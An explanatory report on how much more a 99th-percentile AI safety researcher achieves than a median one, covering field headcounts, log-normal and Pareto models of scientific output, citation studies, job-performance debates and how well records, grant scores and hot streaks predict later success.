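# How much more a top AI safety researcher achieves than a median one, and how to estimate it

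## What is being compared and in what units

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Companies, universities, government institutes and charities employ the researchers, and philanthropic funders pay for some of the work. A funder might have to choose whether a grant should fund one researcher whom colleagues regard as exceptional or four who are competent and typical. The exceptional researcher is the better choice if they achieve ten times as much as a typical one, but not if they achieve only three times as much.

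Employers face a version of the same choice. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations hire very selectively because they are short of senior people who can supervise juniors. An organisation that leaves a post empty while it waits for someone outstanding is betting that the multiple is large. Estimating the multiple requires first specifying what quantity is being compared.

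### Five things "ten times better" can mean

Ada and Ben are two invented researchers who both work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Over three years Ada publishes eight papers and Ben four, so she has twice his output. Experienced readers would trade three of his papers for one of hers, so her papers are also better. Forty teams adopt Ada's main method and two adopt Ben's, so she is ahead by a factor of twenty on outcomes, meaning what follows from the work.

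A rival group, however, was six months from publishing Ada's method. What she gave the forty teams was half a year's head start, or twenty team-years of use. Nobody else was working on Ben's method, and without him his two teams would have waited five years for it, which makes ten team-years. These figures measure counterfactual impact: the difference between what happens with a person's work and what would have happened without it. (A fuller reckoning would also ask who would have had Ada's job if she had turned it down.)

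Lastly, most of the teams that use Ada's method do so to make commercial products more reliable. Only five of her twenty team-years concern failures that could be catastrophic, compared with all ten of Ben's. If each relevant team-year removes the same amount of risk, Ben has removed twice as much as Ada.

| Meaning of "better" | Ada | Ben | Ada's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| More output | 8 papers | 4 papers | 2 |
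| Better output | worth 3 per paper | worth 1 per paper | 3 |
| Larger outcomes | 40 teams | 2 teams | 20 |
| Larger counterfactual impact | 20 team-years | 10 team-years | 2 |
| More risk removed | 5 relevant team-years | 10 relevant team-years | 0.5 |

Another invented pair could just as easily show a multiple that grows down the table. A multiple measured on one row does not carry over to the next. It is tempting to carry over a multiple measured in citations because they are easy to count. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns in its evidence review, *How much do people differ in productivity?*, that citations can be heavy-tailed, with a few very large values making up much of the total, even if scientific ability is not. This can happen when everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations.

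### Who is in the comparison

The median researcher is the person at the 50th percentile of a stated population. "Top researcher" here means the person at the 99th percentile of the same population.

The choice of population can change the answer a great deal. Everyone who has ever published on AI safety includes people who wrote one paper and moved on, so almost any full-time researcher looks prolific beside the median member of that group. The median full-time researcher is harder to surpass, and the finalists for a single job, the people a hiring manager actually chooses between, probably differ even less. In this report, the population is full-time AI safety researchers unless a passage names another group.

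The best recent count of people working in AI safety is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active technical organisations, and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Each organisation's figure is what the author calls "an intuitive guess", made after looking at the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work.

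The guess is probably low. The author concedes that the count may miss many staff at large companies who work on safety some of the time. One reader noticed that the author's figures for past years had all gone up since an earlier edition, and inferred that the true present figure might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. That inference is weaker than it looks, because part of the upward revision came from the new model's cruder assumption that each organisation has had its present headcount since the year it was founded.

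The count is least certain for the big AI companies, where it has 40 researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, with 119 at Anthropic. It counted broadly, including bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all still called the estimates too low, but none supplied a better one.

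A range of 600 to 1,200 technical researchers in late 2025 seems fair, and the number has probably risen since, given the 21% annual growth that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits to its data. For a field of that size, six to twelve people are above the 99th percentile.

Those 600 or more people do different jobs. Going by the labels in the count's list, interpretability groups have about 122 full-time equivalents. Groups that run evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, have 100, half of them at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Active groups devoted to theory have about a dozen people. The labels are rough because each organisation gets only one, so all 40 Anthropic researchers count as interpretability.

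*PSA*, a 2026 forum post, describes the mix differently, claiming that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, which means getting systems far more capable than humans to act as humans intend. It says much of the rest of the field does less direct work on evaluations, risk assessments, policy, and control (safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system works against its users). A commenter called this a significant overstatement and guessed that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including incremental research on today's systems.

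The mix matters because the products are so different. A theorist may produce one proof in two years, an engineer may build a training pipeline that thirty colleagues use every day, and an evaluator may write a report that a company reads in the week before it releases a model. Counting papers can't rank these people, so comparing them requires a unit from the lower rows of the Ada and Ben table, which are the hardest to measure.

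### Two shapes of inequality

Once the population and the unit are fixed, the multiple depends on how unequal people are. Work on this subject relies mostly on two distributions.

A quantity has a log-normal distribution when its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. This tends to happen when many independent factors multiply. If research output is the product of five abilities, for example, a person who is 60% better than typical at each would produce about ten times the typical output, since 1.6 to the fifth power is 10.5.

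One number, σ (the standard deviation of the logarithm), sets how unequal a log-normal population is. The ratio of any percentile to the median is

exp(zσ)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which that percentile lies above the middle of a bell curve. For the 99th percentile z is 2.33. With σ = 1, then, the top researcher stands at exp(2.33), or about 10 times the median. The mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, here about 1.65 times, because the people at the top pull it up. So with σ = 1 a person of exactly average output is already well above the median. The ratio is very sensitive to σ: at σ = 0.5 the top researcher is only 3.2 times the median, and at σ = 1.5 about 33 times.

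In a Pareto distribution, the share of people above a level x falls as a power of x:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the lowest value anyone has, and a smaller exponent α means more inequality. Half the population lies above the median and a hundredth lies above the 99th percentile, so the 99th percentile is 50^(1/α) times the median. With α = 1.7, that also comes to 10.

| | Log-normal, σ = 1 | Pareto, α = 1.7 |
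|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile ÷ median | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 99th percentile ÷ median | 10 | 10 |
| 99.9th percentile ÷ median | 22 | 39 |
| Mean ÷ median | 1.65 | 1.6 |
| Share of the total held by the top 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Share of the total held by the top 1% | 9% | 15% |

The two populations are hard to tell apart below the top 1%, which in a field of 600 is six people. 80,000 Hours call separating the two shapes statistically notoriously difficult, though they think the log-normal usually fits better, if anything. They prefer to report the share of the total that comes from the top 10% or the top 1% instead. That is sensible, but in this example the top-10% share does not show the difference at all.

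The shape of the distribution also matters when the population narrows. Suppose the finalists for a post are the best tenth of the field. Under the log-normal, the 99th percentile among finalists is only about 4 times their median. Under the Pareto it is still 10 times, because the upper part of a Pareto distribution has the same shape as the whole. 80,000 Hours report that real distributions often become more heavy-tailed among high performers, which neither curve does, so extrapolations to the very best few people deserve little trust.

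### Before and after the fact

All of these ratios describe the ex-post distribution, which is the spread of performance seen after the fact. A funder is buying future work, and so needs the ex-ante distribution, which is how expected performance varies across people given only what anyone can know beforehand. The two can differ greatly. In a lottery, for example, winnings are extremely unequal ex post, but every ticket had the same expected value on the day of sale.

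Research output is presumably partly predictable and partly luck. Suppose the log-normal still has σ = 1, and a person's record and references predict half of the variance in the logarithm of output, while luck supplies the rest. Expected output then varies across people with σ = √0.5, about 0.71, and the top multiple falls from 10 to about 5. If the record predicts only a quarter of the variance, σ is 0.5 and the multiple is 3.2. The funder should then take the four typical researchers, even though the best person in the field will still turn out to have done ten times as much as the median one.

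80,000 Hours guesses that people's expected future performance is still heavy-tailed in some important fields, including science, but typically less so than past results suggest.

### The average, the margin and the microdoom

A funder who supports one more researcher gets that researcher's marginal contribution, which is what they add to a field that already has hundreds of people, some of whom have already taken the most promising problems. This differs from the average contribution, which is the whole field's achievement divided by the number of people in it. If total progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers (an assumption made only for illustration), a field that grew by 10% would progress about 5% faster, and a newcomer of average ability would add half of the existing average.

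A field's total contribution can grow while the average falls. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay from November 2025, the author expects a larger field to have more net impact even if growth lowers the average quality of researchers. For example, if 200 people who each contribute 0.4 join 600 who each contribute 1, the average drops to 0.85 while the total rises from 600 to 680. The gain disappears if supervising each newcomer reduces a senior colleague's contribution by 0.4, which is a real possibility given the shortage that MATS found.

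The last row of the Ada and Ben table, risk removed, is usually measured in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Lowering that probability from 10% to 9.9999% removes one microdoom, and lowering it to 9% removes 10,000. Because the change is absolute, cutting a risk by a hundredth of its size removes 1,000 microdooms if the risk started at 10%, but only 100 if it started at 1%.

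Suppose, for illustration, that 600 researchers together lower the risk from 10% to 9%, and that their contributions follow the log-normal with σ = 1. The average contribution is then about 17 microdooms, the median researcher's is about 10, and the top researcher's is about 100. Under the square-root assumption, one more researcher of median ability would add about 5 microdooms.

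## How unequally scientific output is distributed

Older sciences have a century of publication records, which give a first estimate of how large σ might be among researchers. They also show how ordinary or extraordinary a given multiple of the median would be in science. They cannot establish σ for AI safety, where careers are short and publishing habits are unusual.

### Lotka's chemists and Shockley's laboratories

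In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors who appeared in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916. The number of authors with N papers was roughly proportional to 1/N², according to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of Wang and Barabási's textbook *The Science of Science*. For every 100 chemists with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

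Lotka's law is a power law, like the Pareto distribution, but its exponent of 2 describes how many people have exactly N papers. The Pareto exponent α describes how many have more than N, and is lower by one. Lotka's chemists therefore have an α of about 1, so their output is far more unequal than that of the illustrative population with α = 1.7.

Taken literally, the law implies that 61% of authors have a single paper. The median chemist then has one paper, and the chemist at the 99th percentile has about 60. Most of that 60-fold difference comes from counting everyone who ever published.

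William Shockley collected the publication records of staff at research laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that some of them published at least fifty times as fast as others, and that the rates followed a log-normal distribution. This ratio compares the fastest researchers with the slowest, so the ratio of the fastest to the median is much smaller. If a researcher at the 99th percentile publishes 50 times as fast as one at the 1st, they publish √50, or about 7, times as fast as the median.

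Shockley later campaigned for eugenics, and the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* traces those views to this paper. But other evidence also supports the log-normal shape. *Productivity of a Scientist* shows the same curve fitted to more than three million authors in a database of scientific and technical literature from 1969 to 2004.

To explain the shape, Shockley proposed that a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper:

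1. find a good problem
2. make progress on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. be determined enough to submit
8. make the changes that referees ask for

Failure at any hurdle means no paper, so a researcher's publication rate is proportional to the product of the eight chances of success. Someone who is 50% more likely than a colleague to clear each hurdle will publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸). If they have that advantage at only seven hurdles, and a tenth of the colleague's chance at the eighth, they will publish 1.7 times as much.

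If the eight factors are independent, vary equally, and together give σ = 1, about one person in 1,700 would reach 25 times the median, usually through an uneven mix of strengths. A field of 600 to 1,200 people would therefore probably have nobody at that level. Being 50% better than the median at all eight factors is a much rarer way to reach it. Being that good at one factor puts a person in the top eighth of the population, and only one person in 16 million would manage it at all eight.

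Nobody can clear a hurdle more than 100% of the time, which also limits how much more a top scientist can publish than a typical one. If a typical scientist clears each hurdle half the time, a perfect one publishes 256 times as much. If the typical scientist clears each one 80% of the time, a perfect one publishes only about six times as much. The multiplicative account therefore can't determine the size of the multiple without data.

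### Separating the scientist from the luck

Counting papers gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one. Sinatra and colleagues also used citations in a 2016 *Science* paper. Their work is the main evidence on science in Daniel and Todd's 2021 literature review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, which 80,000 Hours summarised.

Sinatra and colleagues began with more than 450,000 papers published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They kept only authors who had published at least ten papers, had never gone more than five years without one, and had careers of at least 20 years. That left 2,887 physicists. For each paper, they counted the citations it received within ten years of publication.

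In their model, the citations c to a paper by scientist i are

c = Q_i × p

where Q_i is a personal factor that stays constant throughout the career and p is luck, which the model draws afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. A scientist who writes N papers gets N draws. The model treats p, Q and N as log-normal, and the means of their natural logarithms come out at 0.92, 0.93 and 3.34. The median physicist in the sample thus wrote e^3.34, or about 28 papers. With a median Q, those papers would collect roughly 10 citations each on average, or about 285 in all.

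Daniel and Todd's tables give the 99th percentile of each factor as a multiple of its median. That ratio is exp(2.33σ), so σ is about 0.96 for luck, 0.57 for the number of papers and 0.46 for Q. Luck therefore accounts for about four fifths of the variance in the logarithm of a single paper's citations. Over 28 papers, luck mostly averages out, and its effect on a physicist's mean citations per paper has a σ of only about 0.23.

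Sinatra and colleagues tested and rejected a simpler model in which every scientist has the same Q. They also found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in their sequence of papers, as one would expect if each scientist's Q stays constant. Liu and colleagues later qualified this slightly. They found that a scientist's best papers cluster in short "hot streaks", although a streak can begin at any time.

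Sinatra and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions also hold in six other disciplines, including biology and economics. Estimates of Q from a scientist's early papers predict later success, though imperfectly.

In the model, Q includes whatever raises a person's citations throughout a career, such as a prestigious laboratory, a popular speciality or a permanent circle of well-known co-authors. It is therefore not a measure of talent alone, although Daniel and Todd call it an "ability factor".

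### What the multiples are

These are the figures from Daniel and Todd's tables that are most relevant to researchers. The last column gives the σ or α that each multiple implies.

| Measure | Population | 99th percentile ÷ median | Share held by the top 1% | Implied spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal factor Q | long-career physicists | 2.9 | 3.1% | σ ≈ 0.46 |
| Papers | long-career physicists | 3.8 | 4.0% | σ ≈ 0.57 |
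| Career citations | long-career physicists | 7.5 | 7.2% | σ ≈ 0.87 |
| *Nature* papers, credit split among co-authors | more prolific *Nature* authors | 9.5 | 14% | α ≈ 1.7 |
| Citations to *Nature* papers, credit split among co-authors | more cited *Nature* authors | 16 | 26% | α ≈ 1.4 |

Career citations are more unequal than either papers or Q because they are roughly the product of the two. If Q and the number of papers were independent, the multiple for their product would be about 5.5. The multiple for career citations is higher, at 7.5, because luck does not quite average out and because prolific physicists tend to have a higher Q, though Daniel and Todd describe this correlation as very weak.

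In Daniel and Todd's figures, the number of papers a physicist writes varies more than Q and multiplies career citations just as directly. Top physicists therefore write both better papers and more of them, and the difference in number matters slightly more. This contradicts Daniel and Todd's conclusion that career citations differ mainly because Q differs.

The *Nature* figures come from a different kind of sample, which covers only the top authors in a single journal between 1958 and 2008. The row for papers includes only people with the equivalent of at least one sole-authored *Nature* paper, about 8% of the authors in the data. The top 1% of that group is therefore less than 0.1% of all *Nature* authors.

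Few scientists publish often in *Nature*, so luck averages out less than it does over a career. Splitting credit also widens the gap between people who work alone and people who work in large teams. Daniel and Todd suspect that elite groups are more unequal in general, because early success has had more time to lead to further success. But in their tables, the multiple for papers is only 3.3 among mathematicians with at least 133 publications, who are surely an elite.

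In the physics figures, the top 10% of scientists get 34% of the citations and the other 90% get 66%, so a scientist in the top group gets about five times as many on average. 80,000 Hours report that people sometimes claim the top 10% get five times as many citations as the other 90%, which is wrong if it refers to total citations.

For AI safety, the physicists seem a better comparison than the *Nature* authors, because they kept doing research rather than just publishing in one very selective journal. By that comparison, the top researcher has about four times as many papers as the median researcher and seven or eight times as many citations.

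### How little "heavy-tailed" means

Mathematicians usually call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under an exponential curve. Every log-normal distribution qualifies, however small its σ. With σ = 0.1, the 99th percentile is 1.26 times the median and the top 1% hold 1.3% of the total. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean isn't heavy-tailed, but its 99th percentile is 1.23 times the median and its top 1% also hold 1.3%. Nobody could tell these two populations apart by looking at their members.

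A thin-tailed distribution can be more unequal than a heavy-tailed one. For example, in the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, the 99th percentile is 3.8 times the median and the top 1% hold 3.6% of the total. Both figures are higher than those for the log-normal Q.

Daniel and Todd make the same point by comparing scientists with cooks. They report that the top 1% of people in medium-complexity jobs, such as cooks, produce 3.7% of the output, close to the 4.0% of papers that come from the top 1% of physicists. The 3.7% cannot be right, because it means the top 1% produce on average 3.7 times the mean, while they put even the best worker in 10,000 at 2.2 times the median. The spread they give implies about 1.85%, so their spreadsheet seems to have doubled the figure. They warn readers that they did not check their spreadsheets with great care. Physicists therefore differ from cooks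 more clearly than the review suggests, with a multiple of 3.8 against 1.7. Daniel and Todd's advice to ask how heavy a tail is, rather than whether it is heavy, still holds.

### The dispute over job performance

Physicists might be unusual, and psychologists have disagreed since 2012 about whether other kinds of work are just as unequal. That year, O'Boyle and Aguinis criticised their profession's usual assumption that performance follows a bell curve. They found that a Pareto distribution better fitted the performance of groups such as researchers, entertainers and athletes. Marritt recounts in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* how the idea then spread into management, where it was used to argue for designing pay around a few stars.

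Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that O'Boyle and Aguinis's extreme results may come from the way they measured performance. They set out seven conditions that a measure should meet, including that it should reflect people's behaviour and combine many instances of it. The blogger mathbabe (2015), in *if you redefine performance magical things happen*, objects to equating performance with output, and asks how much better a professional basketball player has to be to get more time on court. Players who get more time score more points, whatever the difference in skill. When Beck and colleagues looked at points per minute on court, they found no heavy tail in the distribution.

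Their other argument is that samples of elite researchers and athletes come from the upper end of the population, which is skewed even if the whole population follows a bell curve. Suppose that research ability follows a bell curve, that only people above some threshold publish, and that output is proportional to the distance above the threshold. If the threshold is at the mean, the top person who publishes produces 3.8 times as much as the median one. As the threshold rises, the ratio approaches 6.6. Selection from a normally distributed population could therefore explain the whole multiple for physicists' papers and most of the multiple for their citations, but not the multiple of 16 found in *Nature*. A funder who is buying output gets the same multiple whichever explanation is true.

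In *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* (2017), Spain, Credé and colleagues argued that the power-law conclusion does not follow from its premises, and they added the log-normal to the comparison. The missing log-normal comparison seems to me the decisive gap in the 2012 argument, because a Pareto curve can easily fit skewed data better than a bell curve does and still be the wrong curve.

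Aguinis's group has since moved away from the pure power law. Aguinis, Joo and colleagues (2016) analysed 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people, including researchers, and treated the shape of the distribution as varying between jobs. Power laws were more likely where work was complex and autonomous, and they attributed this to cumulative advantage, in which early success brings the means of further success. Daniel and Todd doubt the statistics because the study fits a power law to every dataset without testing whether a log-normal would fit better, and some of its graphs look log-normal to them.

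In *Team Performance*, Bradley and Aguinis (2022) compared how well seven curves fit 274 sets of results from more than 200,000 teams. Only 11% of the sets were normally distributed. Among the rest, 73% best fitted a power law with an exponential cutoff, which starts out like a Pareto distribution and then falls faster. They interpret the cutoff as a sign of diminishing returns, which keep the best teams fairly close in performance. If researchers resemble these teams, a pure Pareto curve overstates how much the very best achieve.

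*The Elusive Linkage Between CEO Pay and Corporate Performance* (2017) raises another objection, to a study in which Aguinis and other colleagues found a power law in the performance of chief executives. Conditions outside a company affect its results, so unequal results do not show that the executives themselves are equally unequal. Citations have the same problem, since they depend on much besides the author.

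The most useful recent test is *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026). It covered 1,323 American computer scientists with National Science Foundation grants, 524 biologists with National Institutes of Health grants, German fighter pilots of the Second World War, American Olympic swimmers and French Olympic fencers. It fitted three curves to the upper part of each group's distribution: a log-normal, a power law, and a thinner-tailed geometric curve that would arise if success were close to a series of independent chances. In all five groups, the log-normal fit best and the power law failed the goodness-of-fit test.

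The comparison somewhat favours the log-normal, because Zhukov and colleagues use the widest slice of data that the log-normal fits adequately. Other curves fitted best in some shorter periods. The geometric curve fitted slightly better than the rest for biologists who won their first grants between 1996 and 2000, when the National Institutes of Health roughly doubled its budget. The power law fitted slightly better for American swimmers from 1980 to 2016, a period that includes Michael Phelps. How unequal people look evidently depends on how plentiful opportunities are, and a field whose funding grows quickly may look more equal for a while.

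In raw totals, the most successful of the 1,323 computer scientists had 79 awards by the study's count, about 10 times the median of 8. This group is somewhat larger than AI safety's technical workforce and excludes everyone who won fewer than two awards.

### Why the two curves are hard to tell apart

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the density of a Pareto distribution is a straight line. The density of a log-normal is a curve with slope

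−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²

where μ is the logarithm of the median. The slope steepens as x grows, but slowly if σ is large. With σ = 2, a tenfold increase in x steepens it by less than 0.6, and over that range a noisy sample will look straight. With σ = 1 the change is 2.3, which should be visible if there are enough people in the tail. There seldom are.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman reanalyzed 24 datasets in which earlier researchers had claimed to find power laws. According to Daniel and Todd, the reanalysis ruled out a power law in seven of them, and in all but one of the other 17, some other curve fitted about as well. Lotka's sample of 6,891 chemists was also too small to show whether a power law fits better than other curves.

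Even someone who knows that a distribution is Pareto has to estimate its exponent, and small errors matter. When one analyst fitted power laws to the number of weeks that authors spent on the *New York Times* bestseller list, two standard software packages gave exponents of 2.08 and 2.20. An exponent of 2.08 implies that the top 1% of authors hold 71% of the weeks, while 2.20 implies 46%.

The choice of curve matters most for estimates of the very best person in the field. For career citations, the 99th percentile is 7.5 times the median. If the distribution is log-normal, the best person in a thousand has about 14 times the median, and the best in 10,000 has about 25 times. With a Pareto distribution that has the same 99th percentile, those multiples are about 25 and 80. The evidence from grants and teams favours the lower figures, but it isn't strong enough to rule out the higher ones for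 a particular field.

### What citations measure

Suppose two papers are equally good and each starts with one citation. Every later author cites one of them, choosing it with probability proportional to the citations it already has. In the long run, every division of the citations between the two papers is equally likely. Half the time, one paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other, and a fifth of the time it ends up with at least nine times as many.

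In the model of Sinatra and colleagues, this kind of snowballing within a single paper is part of the luck term p, which averages out over a career. Snowballing across a career would be more worrying, because a famous author's new papers would attract citations through the name alone. If this effect were strong, Q would rise as a scientist's reputation grew. The physics data count against that, because a constant Q fits them. An advantage that a scientist gains early and keeps for life would still be indistinguishable from ability.

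Shared authorship inflates the paper counts of people who work in large groups, since a paper with ten authors usually counts as a full paper for each of them. *Productivity of a Scientist* notes that laboratory technicians in some fields have their names on more than a hundred papers, sometimes as many as a thousand, though colleagues rarely regard them as the source of the ideas. The same chapter cites a study of more than 15 million scientists, of whom fewer than 1% published every year from 1996 to 2011. This core published 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. These shares may overstate how unequal individual output is, because the core presumably gets credit for every paper that any member co-wrote, including the work of students and collaborators.

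Fields also differ in how much researchers publish and how many people could cite their work. Over five years, the average member of an American history department published 1.2 papers and the average chemist 10.5. Within AI safety, interpretability groups have roughly ten times as many people as theory groups, so a theorist's paper has far fewer potential citers than an equally good interpretability paper.

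Counting only some types of publication can distort measures of output further. In 2017 *US News* ranked computer science departments by their journal papers and ignored conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish most of their work. The Computing Research Association called the ranking "nonsense". A count of journal papers would be no better a measure in AI safety, where much of the work appears at conferences, as preprints or on web forums.

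Survivorship affects the physics figures most because they include only researchers with 20-year careers, which is a severe filter. Researchers apply it partly because it is easier to match papers to authors who have written many. The people it excludes probably have fewer papers and a lower Q, so including them would lower the median and raise the multiple. Lotka's count, which includes everyone who published, is an extreme example of this effect.

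Evidence from long careers also understates how much luck affects short ones, and many AI safety researchers have been in the field for only a few years. For someone with five papers, luck contributes a σ of about 0.52 to their average citations under the physics parameters, compared with 0.46 from Q.

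## How well the best researchers can be recognised in advance

Funders and employers judge candidates by their records, references and interviews, and some of those who look best have merely been lucky. The less accurately this evidence predicts performance, the narrower the ex-ante distribution is compared with the ex-post one.

### How much of an apparent lead to believe

Suppose the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The funder reduces all the evidence about each person to one score, the signal, which also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of ρ with log ability. If someone's signal is z standard deviations above the middle, the best estimate of their log ability is ρσz above the median, rather than σz. The remaining uncertainty has variance σ²(1 − ρ²). It raises everyone's expected ability by the same factor, so it cancels out when the funder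 compares two people. Someone with that signal therefore has an expected ability of

exp(ρσz)

times that of a person with a median signal. This is what the formula implies for a person at the 99th percentile of the signal when σ = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Expected ability ÷ that of a person with a median signal | Chance of really being in the top 1% | Chance of being below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
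| 1 | 10.2 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 16% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 2% | 41% |

With ρ = 0.5, a candidate who appears to be in the top 1% is as likely to be below the median as to actually be in the top 1%. Candidates who look ordinary have an average ability about 1.45 times the median researcher's, because a few of them are excellent.

Luck after the decision does not change the multiple. It raises σ by making results more unequal than ability, but it lowers ρ, the correlation between signal and results, by the same factor, so ρσ stays the same. Studies can therefore use results in place of ability, which nobody can observe directly.

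A funder who is unsure of ρ should average the multiples for its possible values, rather than calculate the multiple from the average ρ. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the average multiple is about 3, whereas the average ρ of 0.4 would give 2.5. Daniel and Todd argue more generally that uncertainty should move people towards acting as if expected performance is heavy-tailed, but not all the way. Their review left them a little less confident, though, that very heavy-tailed distributions of expected performance are common.

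The formula also assumes that ability is log-normal. Suppose one outstanding record looks twice as good as another. If ability has a Pareto tail and the noise in the signal is log-normal, the better record implies about twice the expected ability. If ability is also log-normal and ρ = 0.5, it implies only 1.19 times as much. The evidence from grants and teams is closer to the log-normal case, so even an astonishing record should be heavily discounted.

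### Early papers and school contests

The physics data of Sinatra and colleagues show roughly how fast a publication record becomes informative. On a logarithmic scale, a physicist's average citations per paper correlate with the personal factor Q at 0.43 after one paper, 0.66 after five and 0.89 after 28. A physicist whose first five papers put them at the 99th percentile has an expected Q about 2.0 times that of a physicist with a median record, compared with 2.9 times for someone whose Q itself is at the 99th percentile.

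The model implies these figures, and they overstate how well a funder could identify the best researchers in advance, because they rely on ten years of citations to each paper. Still, Daniel and Todd report that past citations predict both future citations and awards such as the Nobel Prize in a range of disciplines.

Some signals predict research success before a career begins. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, and found that each extra point out of 42 was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. Compounded over ten points, that is 29% more publications and 55% more citations. The contestants are already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so the score separates people whom a school exam could not tell apart. Agarwal and Gaule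 acknowledge that the score reflects training as well as talent, but this hardly matters for prediction.

The University of Bath's article on *Invisible Geniuses* also reports that a gold medallist at the Olympiad is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as a PhD graduate from a top-ten programme. The difference in average ability could be far smaller. Suppose log ability is normally distributed with σ = 1 in two groups, and one group's mean is 1 higher. That group's average ability is then 2.7 times as high, but its members are about 33 times as likely to clear a bar that only one in 10,000 of the other group clears.

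### What grant reviewers can see

Grant reviewers read a detailed plan as well as the applicant's record. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer high-impact publications. The relationship persisted after they controlled for the applicant's publications, previous grants and institution, so reviewers seem to have noticed something beyond reputation. The effect is modest, though. If it compounds, a score two standard deviations better is associated with about 1.4 times as many citations.

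In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the correlation between score and citations was only about 0.09. If you took one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the one with the better score would be the more cited one 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues concluded that reviewers can recognise weak applications but can hardly rank the strong ones.

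Their figures can also be read more favourably. On their fitted line, each one-percentile improvement in score goes with 9.6 more citations, so a grant with the best score has about 190 more than a grant at the 20th percentile. The median grant has only 128 citations in all. The correlation is tiny because citations vary so much, with a standard deviation of about 600. A funder who wants as many citations as possible in total should care about the difference in averages, even if individual grants remain unpredictable. But part of that difference may be spurious. Fang and colleagues point out that later grants tended to have better scores and that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004.

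Much of the gap between the two papers comes from range restriction. When everyone in a sample has a similar score, the score cannot account for much of the variation in their results. If selection on a signal shrinks its standard deviation to a fraction k of what it was, a correlation of ρ becomes

ρk / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k²)

Percentile scores for all applications would have a standard deviation of about 29. In Fang and colleagues' sample it is 5.6, so k is about 0.19. Applying the formula in reverse to their correlation of 0.09 gives a correlation of about 0.4 among all applications. That is probably too high, because it assumes that the same linear relationship between score and citations holds for all the applications the NIH turned down, which would predict negative citation counts for those with the worst scores.

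Psychologists who study hiring have had trouble with the same correction. In 2022 Sackett, who also took part in the dispute over job performance, argued with colleagues that earlier reviews had overcorrected for range restriction. Their revision cut the estimated correlation between general mental ability tests and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews had the highest correlation, at 0.42. For someone who scores at the 99th percentile on a mental ability test, with σ = 1, the revision lowers predicted performance from 3.3 times the median to 2.1 times. These correlations come mostly from supervisors' ratings in ordinary jobs, so they are only a rough guide to research.

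### Hot streaks

A track record is also less informative if people's performance changes over time. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared the order of papers in 20,040 scientists' careers with random reorderings. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. This pattern fitted a model in which each scientist has a baseline and a temporary period of better work.

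By their estimate, 90% of scientists have at least one hot streak, and about two thirds of those have only one. A streak typically lasts about 3.7 years and can start anywhere in a scientist's sequence of papers. Scientists publish no faster during a streak, so a funder can't spot one by counting papers. A funder could spot it from citations, but the streak may be over by the time they accumulate. Funders who assume that recent success will continue will therefore overestimate some people and underestimate others whose streak has yet to come.

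Liu and colleagues also found that scientists whose typical work is better do better work during their streaks. A person's typical papers are therefore a reasonable guide to how good their best period will be, but they don't show when it will come.

There may be some warning of a hot streak. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) found that scientists' work was more varied than chance would predict before a streak and less varied during it. This is consistent with scientists trying many topics and then concentrating on one that works. But the study identified streaks in hindsight, so it doesn't show how often a varied period is followed by no streak.

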